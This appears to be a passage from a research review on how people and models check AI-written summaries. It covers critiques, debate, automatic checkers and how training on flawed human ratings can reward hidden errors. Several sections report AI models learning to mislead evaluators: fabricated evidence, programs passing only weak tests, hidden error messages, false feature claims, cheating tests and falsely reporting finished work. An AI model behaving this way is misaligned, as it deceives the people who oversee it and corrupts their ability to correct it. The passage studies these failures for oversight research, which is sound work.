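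The second study compared three ways to present the record: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. Each display was used with different tasks, so these figures allow only a rough comparison. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, or that they could see supporting evidence.

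For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the relevant steps and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

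The published averages also imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the two extra correct verdicts came from accepting more right answers rather than from catching more errors. People became faster at rejecting wrong answers, but also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

One possible cause is that the checklist relied on the agent's own account, so the display showed a green tick even when the agent falsely reported that it had met a requirement. The researchers suspect that these ticks made people more confident. Citations after every sentence of a summary could have a similar effect on a rater who doesn't open them.

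The study was too small to rule out an improvement in accuracy, and even the time saved could be due to chance. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have made the displays matter less. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life.

### Relying too much on help

AI assistance can persuade people that a sound summary is flawed, as some of GPT-4's suggestions did in Subbiah and colleagues' study of short stories. It can also reassure people about a flawed summary. *Human-AI Complementarity* tested ten versions of an AI assistant on people checking whether sentences were factually accurate, to find out which kinds of help make people rely on AI too much.

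The AI system was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But the researchers mainly wanted human help with the 280 sentences on which the system had low confidence. The system was right about only 60.5% of these, compared with 71.3% for the majority verdict of unaided raters. When raters saw the system's verdict, explanation and confidence, they tended to follow the verdict even when it was wrong. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, they did better when the system was right and no worse when it was wrong.

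The researchers then used the AI system's verdict where it was confident, and otherwise used the verdicts of raters who had quotations to help them. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. But as raters gained practice, the quotations stopped helping, and assistance that included the AI system's verdicts made them less accurate.

These results suggest showing raters evidence without a verdict, but a critique has to include a judgement that something is wrong. A specific critique is at least easy to check. For example, a rater can check the claim that soldiers took Yafa's father, not her mother, by looking for that scene. The predicted scores that Saunders and colleagues displayed are harder to justify, because they resemble the confidence figures that caused over-reliance and may have encouraged some raters to accept a critique without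 checking it.

People don't always follow wrong advice. The law students caught most of the AI system's mistakes, although they accepted a few that unaided students had avoided. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, they adopted its answer more than half the time, but their accuracy didn't fall, so many of them might have been wrong without it.

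Another possible safeguard is to have a second AI system argue against the first. In an experiment from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, sometimes the false one, accuracy stayed at about 50%.

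Confidence was also a better guide to accuracy after a debate than with the agent checklist. Of the people who read a debate about their own question, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

Still, 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two statements, and the participants had no source to check. The same paper reports that earlier debates about long texts helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly. Checking a summary of a novel is closer to the first situation, since the novel is available but the rater hasn't read it. A second model could answer each critique with a quotation from the book, which would make false critiques easier to dismiss. This would help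 less with flaws that neither model mentions.

Even a correct critique can draw attention away from other flaws. Suppose a rater checking the footbridge summary sees a critique that the bridge reopened in May, not April. They confirm it, adopt it and move on, without noticing that the summary leaves out the six untested cables. Without the critique, they might have read more of the news item and found the omission.

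The results of Saunders and colleagues do not rule out this effect. Assisted raters adopted about as many AI critiques as unaided raters wrote in total. These made up most of the critiques they reported, so they probably wrote fewer of their own than unaided raters did. Some would have had no reason to write a critique that was already on the list, but others may have stopped looking for flaws. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could plant two flaws in a summary and show raters a critique of only one. If they found the other flaw less often than unaided raters did, the critique would have distracted them.

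Asking raters to write their own critiques before they see the model's might prevent this. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to make their own decision first. It would take longer, but raters would search the summary without knowing which flaws the model had found.

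## What models detect and what they can explain

To help a rater with critiques, a model has to recognise that a summary is flawed and then state the flaw so that a person can confirm it. The first ability doesn't guarantee the second. Saunders and colleagues give the example of telling cats from dogs, which people do easily without being able to explain why a particular photograph of a cat doesn't show a dog. If a model can only report that a summary of a novel is probably flawed, the rater still has to search the whole novel for the flaw.

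A good explanation can also help when nobody could have given the right answer unaided. Suppose no programmer knows about a certain common security hole. People labelling code as safe or unsafe will miss it, so a model trained to predict their labels won't learn to flag it. But if a model describes the hole clearly, a programmer can check the description against the code and might be convinced.

### Choosing between two summaries

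Saunders and colleagues compared the two abilities by turning each into a way of choosing between summaries. One model wrote the summaries, scored them for flaws and critiqued them, so any difference couldn't come from using a better model for one of the jobs. To get the flaw score, the researchers asked the model whether a summary had any flaws and compared the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no":

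$$\text{flaw score} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

In the main version of the test, the model writes two summaries of the same passage on the same topic. There are then three ways to choose one.

| Measure | Which summary it selects |
|---|---|
| Generator | Either one, at random |
| Discriminator | The one with the lower flaw score |
| Critique | The one with the less severe critique, after the model has written a critique of each and a person has judged whether the critiques are valid and how serious the flaws are |

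Suppose one summary of the footbridge story gives the wrong reopening date and the other is sound. The discriminator succeeds if it gives the first summary the higher flaw score, whatever the reason. The critique method succeeds only if the model writes a criticism of the first summary that a person finds both true and serious. If the model criticises a comma in the first and a missing detail in the second, the person's judgements will favour the summary with the wrong date.

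Raters then compare the selected summary with one picked at random from the same two. Even perfect selection wins only 75% of these comparisons. Half of the time the random pick is the selected summary itself, which counts as half a win, and the other half of the time it is the worse summary, which always loses:

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \times 1 = \frac{3}{4}.$$

More generally, a method that selects the better summary with probability $q$ has a win rate of $\frac{1}{4} + \frac{q}{2}$. Guessing gives a win rate of 50%, and being right 70% of the time gives 60%, so any difference in win rate reflects a difference in accuracy twice as large. Raters could also call two different summaries equally good, which lowers the maximum win rate a little.

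### The gap on summaries and on puzzles

On summaries, the critique method did better than random choice, and the discriminator did better still. The researchers saw no sign of this gap shrinking across five models of increasing capability. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not or cannot put into critiques.

Raters found larger models' critiques of their own summaries helpful more often, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. The share of summaries in which raters found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest model to over 30% for the strongest. But discrimination seems to have improved about as fast as critiquing, so the gap between the two stayed about the same.

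The same test on four artificial tasks gave mixed results. Here a program knew the right answer and could check every critique.

- In a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, where the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, the discriminator was better, as it was on summaries.
- In adding six-digit numbers and answering multiple-choice questions about a text, the critique method was better. An appendix to the paper adds putting words in alphabetical order to this group.

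The size of the gap therefore depends on the task. Saunders and colleagues expect it to be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks than on puzzles.

The critique method has an advantage in this test, which may explain the reversals. A person or program discards invalid critiques, so the model can offer a low-confidence objection without being penalised if it is wrong. The discriminator's judgements get no such check, but it still did better than the critique method on summaries.

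When people saw eight critiques per summary and judged the summary by the most serious valid one, the critique method improved but still seemed to fall short of the discriminator. So the problem wasn't just that the model had only one attempt at each critique, either.

### Whether the gap is hidden knowledge

A high flaw score doesn't prove that the model has found a particular flaw. The model might recognise the style of a contractor whose summaries often contained errors, and give anything in that style a high score. It would then have no specific flaw to report. The puzzles don't have this problem, because they have no human writers.

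The ground truth is also weak because it relies on raters' judgments of which summaries were better, and similar raters found only 27% of planted flaws without help. If raters consistently miss a certain kind of error, a method that avoids it gets no credit. The flaw score may also have an unfair advantage, because the model learned it from the labels of the same kind of rater who picks the better summary. It can therefore do well by predicting what those raters will object to, even if it misses the same errors they do.

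The model could sometimes describe a flaw in an answer that it scored as probably sound. Asked what was strange about a story, it answered that the story was about a world with an eighth day. The flaw score was only 0.36, so the model rated the answer as more likely sound than flawed. But it had to write a critique of every answer, whatever the score, and in one critique of this answer it wrote that the answer should mention that not everyone lives in all eight days. A person judged this critique helpful.

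### A small test of debate

Saunders and colleagues also tried something close to a two-step debate, in which one model gives an answer, another writes the best critique it can, and a person accepts the answer only if the critique is not helpful. In their test, a model replaced the person by predicting whether a person would find the critique helpful.

The researchers used the pairs of honest and misleading summaries from the planted-flaw experiment, so the right choice didn't depend on raters noticing anything. Their largest model wrote several critiques of each summary. They took the highest predicted helpfulness among those critiques as a measure of how bad the summary was, and chose the summary with the lower figure as the honest one. They compared this method with using the flaw score directly.

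Accuracy rose as the model wrote more critiques, but it stayed below the flaw score's accuracy and seemed to be levelling off. This suggests that, for training a better summariser, a simple two-step debate would give a worse signal than asking raters directly whether a summary has flaws.

The researchers gave several reasons not to generalise from this:

- The helpfulness score may favour trivial objections over severe ones. A model that predicted severity might do better.
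- The raters' labels for these summaries were probably wrong through occasional carelessness, which averages out with enough training data. Debate should help more where people are misled in a consistent direction, because checking a critique may be less prone to that bias than judging the whole summary.
- Larger models might succeed where this one failed.

The first reason could explain why accuracy levelled off. In the example about Mike Pompeo's view of human rights, the correction of "principals" to "principles" had a predicted helpfulness of 0.73. A model that writes enough critiques will probably find an equally small and certain flaw in an honest summary too, and the highest score will then be of little use in identifying the misleading summary.

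Recchia and colleagues worry more broadly that training a model to win debates could teach it to choose an answer it can defend over a better one that it can't. For example, a debater arguing for the most likely next word in a document may have a well-founded preference for one word, based on many statistical patterns that it can't put into an argument, while another word is easier to defend. If it chooses the easier word, the judge sees a clear argument for a worse answer. The same could happen wherever pattern recognition works better than explicit reasoning.

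### Automatic checkers on stories and novels

If models recognise flaws better than they explain them, an alternative is to let them check summaries without a person. This works fairly well on short texts. Alfano and colleagues tested an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-72B, on English news summaries, and its balanced accuracy was 87.5%, where guessing would give 50%. It averaged 80% across eight collections in seven languages, which also included answers to questions.

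Stories were much harder for the models of 2024. Subbiah and colleagues ran several automatic methods on their 96 summaries of short stories, and none exceeded 70% balanced accuracy. The best method on the full set split each summary into claims and had GPT-4 check each claim. It scored 65%, catching 70% of the easy unfaithful summaries and about half of the hard ones. Other methods barely distinguished faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. Mixtral, asked to reason before answering, judged 97% of the summaries faithful, and MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, judged 18% faithful, when 37.5% actually were.

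The gap between the best automatic method and human experts depended on which human labels were used to score them. The method scored 67% and the experts 69% against the three annotators' labels, but 65% and 86% against the expanded labels. The experts' 86% is somewhat inflated because their own objections went into those labels, but the method was clearly further behind than the first comparison suggested.

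Kim and colleagues tried to automate the checking of their book summaries, which had cost $40 each to check by hand. On seven novels, they gave models 723 claims, of which readers had marked 69 as unfaithful. The best checker was Claude 3 Opus with the whole book in view. Its F1 score for unfaithful claims was 58 out of 100. F1 combines the detection rate and precision:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{detection rate} \times \text{precision}}{\text{detection rate} + \text{precision}}.$$

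Opus accepted 28 of the 69 unfaithful claims and caught the other 41. Its F1 score of 58 implies that it also raised about 31 false alarms. A reader who checked all of its roughly 72 objections would have found more than two in five to be wrong, and would still have missed 28 errors.

A model given only the quotations that human readers had chosen as evidence did worse at checking claims than one given the book or five automatically retrieved short passages. The quotations were relevant, but apparently too short to settle the claims without their context. Opus most often went wrong when a claim was about something outside the narrative, when the judgement needed common sense, or when it confused characters.

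*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) introduced NoCha, a stricter test with 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims about recent novels, one true and one false. A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly, so a model that accepts every claim scores zero and one that guesses scores 25%. In one pair, the true claim is that a character cannot work out what kind of portal a key opens, and the other claim, that she can, is false because the "key" is really a cure for a poison. People who had read the books found the pairs easy, but the best model at the time got 55.8% of them right.

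A model may get both verdicts right without having understood the twist. *CLIPPER* (2025) uses the same kind of pairs on 479 older novels and also asks the model to explain each verdict. Its accuracy score depends only on the verdicts, but requiring both verdicts in a pair to be correct makes a model less likely to be right for the wrong reason.

### Tracing a claim back to the book

The clearest improvement since then comes from breaking up the checking. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, checked summaries that a model had built in stages, as in Wu's tree. Their method works backwards from the final summary:

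1. A model splits the summary into claims. For each claim, it reads the texts that fed directly into the summary and selects sentences that support or refute the claim.
2. It decides whether those sentences support the whole claim.
3. If they do, it moves one stage back, to the texts that served as input for the ones containing those sentences. If they don't, it searches everything behind the texts it has just read, in case it overlooked some support.
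4. It continues until it reaches the book, or until the claim has failed a set number of checks in a row.

If an intermediate summary supports a claim but the book doesn't, the claim must have gone wrong somewhere between the two, so the method also shows where the error probably arose. The program accepts only sentences that exist in the texts, so the evidence can't contain invented quotations.

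The researchers tested it on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books, averaging 118,000 tokens.

| Method | Unsupported claims caught | Objections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing, stopping after three failed checks | 71% | 76% |
| Tracing, stopping after one failed check | 86% | 44% |
| Retrieving the 15 most similar passages | 70% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the whole book | 31% | 34% |
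| GPT-4.1 Mini with the whole book | 18% | 68% |

These percentages imply that 96 of the claims were unsupported. The method caught 68 of them and raised 22 false alarms when it stopped after three failures. Retrieval with the same model, GPT-4o, caught 67 but raised about 102 false alarms. Stopping the method after one failure instead of three caught 15 more errors but raised over 80 more false alarms. An overseer can choose between these settings depending on whether missed errors or wasted checks matter more.

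The F1 for unsupported claims works out at about 73, compared with Opus's 58 in Kim's test. The scores aren't directly comparable, because Metropolitansky and Larson generated new summaries and counted partly supported claims as unsupported, while Kim's test excluded such claims. But the whole-book models in the table were tested on the same claims as the tracing method and did far worse, so checking in small steps seems to have helped a lot.

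The method would probably still accept some of the errors that Wu's raters missed. When a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* seems to support the false claim of a marriage proposal, every step down the tree confirms it. The rest of the chapter would refute the claim, but the search may never reach that text because it goes back only from texts that supplied evidence.

Access to the whole book may help newer models more than it helped these. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and current models are much stronger, so the table is a better guide to how the methods compare than to how well models can check a novel today. However, *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) tested seven leading models on the plots, settings and passage of time in novels, and found that none kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, about half the length of the books in Kim's study.

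Models also get moderate results when checking summaries of research papers, which are shorter than novels. *Sci-Surf* (2026) used a DeepSeek reasoning model to check digests of full papers, and the model's verdicts agreed with people's at a kappa of 0.45. The paper calls this a reasonably reliable substitute for human evaluation. That may be fair for comparing summarisers over 1,000 digests, but it is weak support for trusting the verdict on any single digest.

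### Models that argue about a summary

In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) noticed that models, once told that a summary was unfaithful, could often explain the error correctly even when they had not found it unprompted. This is nearly the reverse of the gap that Saunders and colleagues found on summaries.

The researchers used this to design a debate among four copies of a model. Two start from the position that the summary is faithful and two from the position that it isn't, whatever they would have concluded alone. They argue for up to three rounds and can change their minds. If they still disagree, more copies of the model read the arguments and decide by majority vote. These are the balanced accuracies for Llama 3 70B on four collections of summaries.

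| | Meetings | Media interviews | CNN news | XSum news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, asked directly | 68% | 56% | 60% | 68% |
| Debate without assigned positions | 69% | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Debate with assigned positions | 75% | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| Three such debates, with all agents voting | 78% | 69% | 69% | 74% |

Without assigned positions, debate clearly helped only on the interviews. Most of the gain on the other collections came from making some copies argue that the summary was wrong. This found more errors but also produced more false alarms, as GPT-4's suggestions had in the study by Subbiah and colleagues.

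Some disagreements came from ambiguity rather than mistakes. Linguists judged that 131 of 770 sentences from the meeting summaries could be read as either faithful or unfaithful. When the researchers removed these, the models' verdicts agreed better with human labels. A debate in which both sides have good arguments can also be informative without a winner, because the arguments helped a model identify the ambiguous sentences. Its balanced accuracy was 71% with the arguments, compared with 59% when it had only a list of types of ambiguity.

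These sources were far shorter than novels, and models judged the debates, so the results don't show whether a person reading the arguments would reach the right verdict, or whether debate would work when the evidence is scattered through a book.

### Verdicts with unreliable reasons

Automatic checkers usually give reasons for their verdicts, but researchers seldom check those reasons. Alfano and colleagues trained their own checkers on judgements that a model had written about sound and corrupted summaries. They kept a judgement if its verdict matched the expected label, regardless of its explanation. A model trained this way could learn to reach correct verdicts for wrong reasons, and its accuracy score would not show this.

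A sensible explanation may also have little to do with how the model reached its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a study of models that judge summaries, describes earlier experiments in which models relied on hidden hints to answer questions but left the hints out of their written reasoning. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know why a model rejected a summary, but it matters less to a rater with a specific critique. If the critique says that the bridge reopened in May, the rater can look up the date without knowing what led the model to write it.

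All the checkers for novels and stories described here assess only what a summary contains, so they can't flag omissions. The critics that Saunders and colleagues trained could at least flag that something was missing, and a rater could then judge whether it mattered.

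## Training models on judgements that miss errors

The raters in Saunders and colleagues' experiment missed 55% of the planted flaws, even with critiques from a model. If developers train a model on ratings like these, it receives no penalty for the flaws that raters miss, and it receives a higher reward when those flaws make a summary more appealing.

Suppose a model writes three kinds of summary of the footbridge story equally often, and a reward model has learned these scores from raters.

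| Summary | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge reopened on 19 April with two new cables. | Wrong date, which raters notice | 0 |
| The bridge reopened on 19 May after winter road salt had rusted two cables. | Invented cause, which raters miss | 2 |
| The bridge reopened on 19 May with two new cables. The article doesn't give the cause of the rust. | None | 1 |

Raters like an explanation, so the invented cause beats the cautious summary. With these scores it would win 73% of comparisons. The method Stiennon and colleagues used maximises the score $r$ minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, and a number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best possible result gives each summary $y$ the probability

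$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

| | Before training | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | 33% | 9% | 2% |
| Invented cause | 33% | 67% | 87% |
| Cautious and correct | 33% | 24% | 12% |

Raters would find errors in 2% of summaries, down from a third, even though the true share of summaries with an error would rise from two in three to nearly nine in ten. Training would improve the summaries by removing the wrong dates, but it would also make the model less likely to write that the article gives no cause.

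Training can also reward a model for leaving things out. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You*, an AI assistant installs software while the user watches the log, and it can send error messages where the user never looks. A user who sees no error message can't tell whether the installation failed. If they assume the best, they reward the assistant for hiding the failure. A model that leaves the six untested cables out of its summary is rewarded in the same way if the reader assumes the best. In theory, a user who knew exactly how the assistant behaved and reasoned perfectly could allow for hidden errors, but the researchers call this unrealistic.

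*High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that learned to omit information when trained with an automatic reward. The model summarised information about a person from several sources, and one version of the reward depended on how confidently a correct prediction could be made from the summary. With that reward, the model learned to write mostly about the person's activities and included little from the other sources, apparently because those details barely changed the prediction.

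### Random misses and blind spots

Real raters notice an invented detail some of the time. Let $d$ be the chance that they notice it, $c$ the score the summary loses if they do, and $g$ the score it gains if they don't. The invention pays on average if

$$(1-d)\,g > d\,c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{g}{c} > \frac{d}{1-d}.$$

Saunders's unaided raters detected 27% of flaws. At that rate, a model benefits on average from inventing a detail if the gain when raters miss it is more than 37% of the loss when they catch it. With AI critiques, raters detected 45% of flaws, which raises that threshold to 82%. Assistance that still misses most flaws could therefore remove much of the incentive to invent details.

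If raters miss errors at random, for example because they are tired, the misses mostly add noise. One rater overlooks a wrong date and another catches the next one, so a reward model trained on enough comparisons still learns to penalise wrong dates, but too lightly. More labels make the estimate of this penalty more precise but don't make the penalty larger, so a summary can still score higher with an appealing error than without it.

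When every rater misses the same kind of error, training doesn't penalise the model for it, however many labels the developers collect. Asking people often enough can cancel out their random mistakes, but avoiding a systematic mistake requires asking different questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes this distinction for debates between AI systems.

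The post also warns against relying on a low average error rate. People may be wrong about only a small share of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer the debate towards those questions. A summariser could similarly come to favour claims that raters misjudge. If raters misjudge 1% of the claims in ordinary summaries, such claims could make up a much larger share after training.

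UK AISI proposes letting one debater overrule the human judge on a small, fixed share of questions, so that an argument wins only if it would still succeed with that share of the judge's answers wrong. Choosing the share is difficult when nobody knows the right answers.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in oversight. Zhang and colleagues suggest that if raters accept long, mostly correct texts despite local errors, models trained on their labels may inherit this Averaging Bias.

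### Too much optimisation and too much length

Stiennon and colleagues showed in 2020 that training a summariser too hard on a reward model can make its summaries worse. They trained models on an early version of their reward model, with different penalties for moving away from the starting model, and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Optimising for ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference, also improved summaries at first and then made them worse, but the decline began sooner and the summaries never got as good.

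In this case the raters could see that the summaries had become worse. The reward model was at fault because it had learned from a limited set of comparisons and predicted poorly on unfamiliar text. A reward model that matched the raters' judgement perfectly would have avoided this decline, but it would also have missed any errors the raters missed.

In an earlier summarisation project, raters thought the model's summaries were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. The raters preferred summaries that copied from the source, and the model learned to copy heavily. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their raters closely, answering questions in a shared chat room and giving regular feedback. Their raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). This works for Reddit posts, which a researcher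 can read in a minute, but with a novel the researchers might miss the same errors as the raters.

The trained models also wrote longer summaries than the people who had written the posts, and longer summaries can cover more. After the researchers controlled for length, the preference for their largest model's summaries over the human-written ones fell by about five percentage points, to around 65%. The reward model favoured length more than people did. When an edit made a summary both better and shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 63% of the time.

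Later work often includes summary length in the reward. *SUMONE* (2026), a method for summarising an AI agent's history, subtracts a penalty that grows with the summary's length, because the rest of its reward could favour summaries that keep nearly everything. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) also penalises length. The researchers read 200 summaries to check whether the model was repeating topic words to raise its score, and found no sign of this. Such a check is good at catching crude tricks but much worse at catching errors that the researchers would also miss.

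### Answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes errors harder for people to detect. They used question answering and programming rather than summarisation. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question about a long story and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story available. In the second, a model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to judge it and could run it. The judges earned more for correct judgements.

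The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model based on judgements of this task and once with a reward model based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests of each problem, because they had noticed that people mostly wrote a few simple tests.

| | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after RLHF | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF |
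|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The paper reports that false approvals rose by 24.1% for stories and 18.3% for programs, meaning percentage points. In relative terms, people approved wrong outputs about 60% more often after training. The models' correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, people judging the stories did worse than chance.

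Evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier. But the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. In an example about open-access publishing, it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

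The trained model's programs were harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. These models improved, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

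### What the reward model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that neither reward model for QuALITY received the story. The input to each was only the question, the two answers and the argument, so the models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

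The model in training usually couldn't find the answer either, because the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the question, and it classified 86% to 89% of them as insufficient. Without the information it needed or any penalty for wrong answers, the model could improve its score only by becoming more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

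They then gave both models the full story. This required a newer model with a longer context window, and they also changed the prompts and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original study had found no improvement.

The critics attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but one of their tests contradicts this. When they kept the new model and prompts but removed the full story again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The choice of model or the prompts must therefore also have mattered. The critics examined only the version with general preferences. They also didn't repeat the part with human judges, so nobody knows how often people would approve the corrected model's wrong answers.

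The programming result has fewer problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the training, but would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

Wen's team replied in the forum version of *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*. They describe the flaws in the reward models as part of the design. They say they withheld the story to imitate realistic supervision, since people with little time can't check every answer against a long text. They also point out that they never told the models to deceive anyone or rewarded deception directly, and that popular training software commonly cuts texts short.

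The reply is reasonable as a defence of studying weak supervision, but the paper didn't mention that the reward model lacked the story. A person with three minutes can at least look up a quotation, but the reward model couldn't check anything, like a rater who scores a book summary without opening the book. The QuALITY result is good evidence that a model trained under those conditions can mislead people, but poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF does so. The critics do accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

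### Evidence from newer studies

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in a simulated shop. An AI assistant helped a customer who could see only the prices, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about a feature the customer wanted. They compared a small Llama 3 model before and after RLHF aimed at customer satisfaction.

When the assistant had no information about the feature, the share of cases in which it claimed that the product had it rose from 21% before training to 85% afterwards. The share in which it said it didn't know fell from 62% to 10%. When it knew that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 12% to 68%. The assistant's own probability estimates suggested that it had become less inclined to report the facts, but not much more confused about them.

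This resembles the footbridge example, because an invented answer pleases someone who can't check it. But shoppers' immediate satisfaction is a different signal from the judgement of paid raters told to look for errors, as Chandna and colleagues also stress. The study also measured what *Machine Bullshit* calls paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, an output might report a fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risks. A rater who checked the claim about returns against the source would find it faithful.

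*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* extends the concern to AI systems that do research. Their remaining mistakes should mostly be ones that reviewers are unlikely to catch. The paper cites developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. A false report of finished work is a kind of unfaithful summary. But these figures don't show that training on human judgements caused the behaviour, and the paper says many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

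There is little evidence on summaries themselves. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper on medical notes, remarks that newer models' errors have become subtler, with plausible but unverifiable statements replacing outright inventions, but it does not measure the change. A direct test would have raters look for errors in summaries from the same model before and after RLHF, then compare detection rates using a reliable list of the errors in each summary.

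More training may not always make hidden errors worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, argues that improving the measured reward can make true quality better, worse or no different. It therefore recommends measuring the gap between reward and quality each time, since the reward alone can't reveal it. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wenbin Wu corrupted half of the preference labels. The reward model's scores still kept rising, but choosing answers by those scores worked no better than choosing at random.

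### Rewarding work that people can check

Developers could also reward a model for making its errors easy to find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They had found that rewarding a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder for people to follow. So they trained a large model, the prover, alongside a smaller one, the verifier, which had to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

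The prover played two roles. It received the highest reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when it played the helpful role, and for wrong solutions that did so when it played the sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained the verifier on both kinds of solution, so it learned to resist the tricks that had worked before.

Over the rounds of training, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones, although no people took part in the training. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can learn to hide errors from people by practising on a weaker checker, though the researchers deliberately rewarded it for doing so.

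The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a loss in accuracy the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite the first model's solutions so they are easier to check. Accuracy didn't fall, but the researchers haven't yet measured how much the rewriting helps people.

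Kirchner and colleagues needed problems with known answers, which summaries of books don't have, but planted errors might serve instead. A sneaky summariser could add a recorded error to a sound summary, while a helpful one could write faithful summaries for a weaker model to check, perhaps giving a quotation for each claim. However, a summariser might learn to avoid true statements that are hard to support with a quotation, such as claims about a novel's themes.

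Other methods reward a summary for the information it preserves, without using human ratings. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to keep as much information about the source as possible within a fixed length, and reports that its summaries were more factually grounded than those from other training methods. *SUMONE* hides blocks of the source and tests how well a model can reconstruct them from the summary. It scores each reconstruction for precision (the share of its content that the hidden block supports) and recall (the share of the block that it recovers).

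The recall score penalises omissions, which raters often miss. But it weights every block equally, so the sentence about untested cables counts no more than any other passage of the same length. Because a language model assigns the scores, a summariser trained on them could also learn to exploit whatever that model fails to detect.
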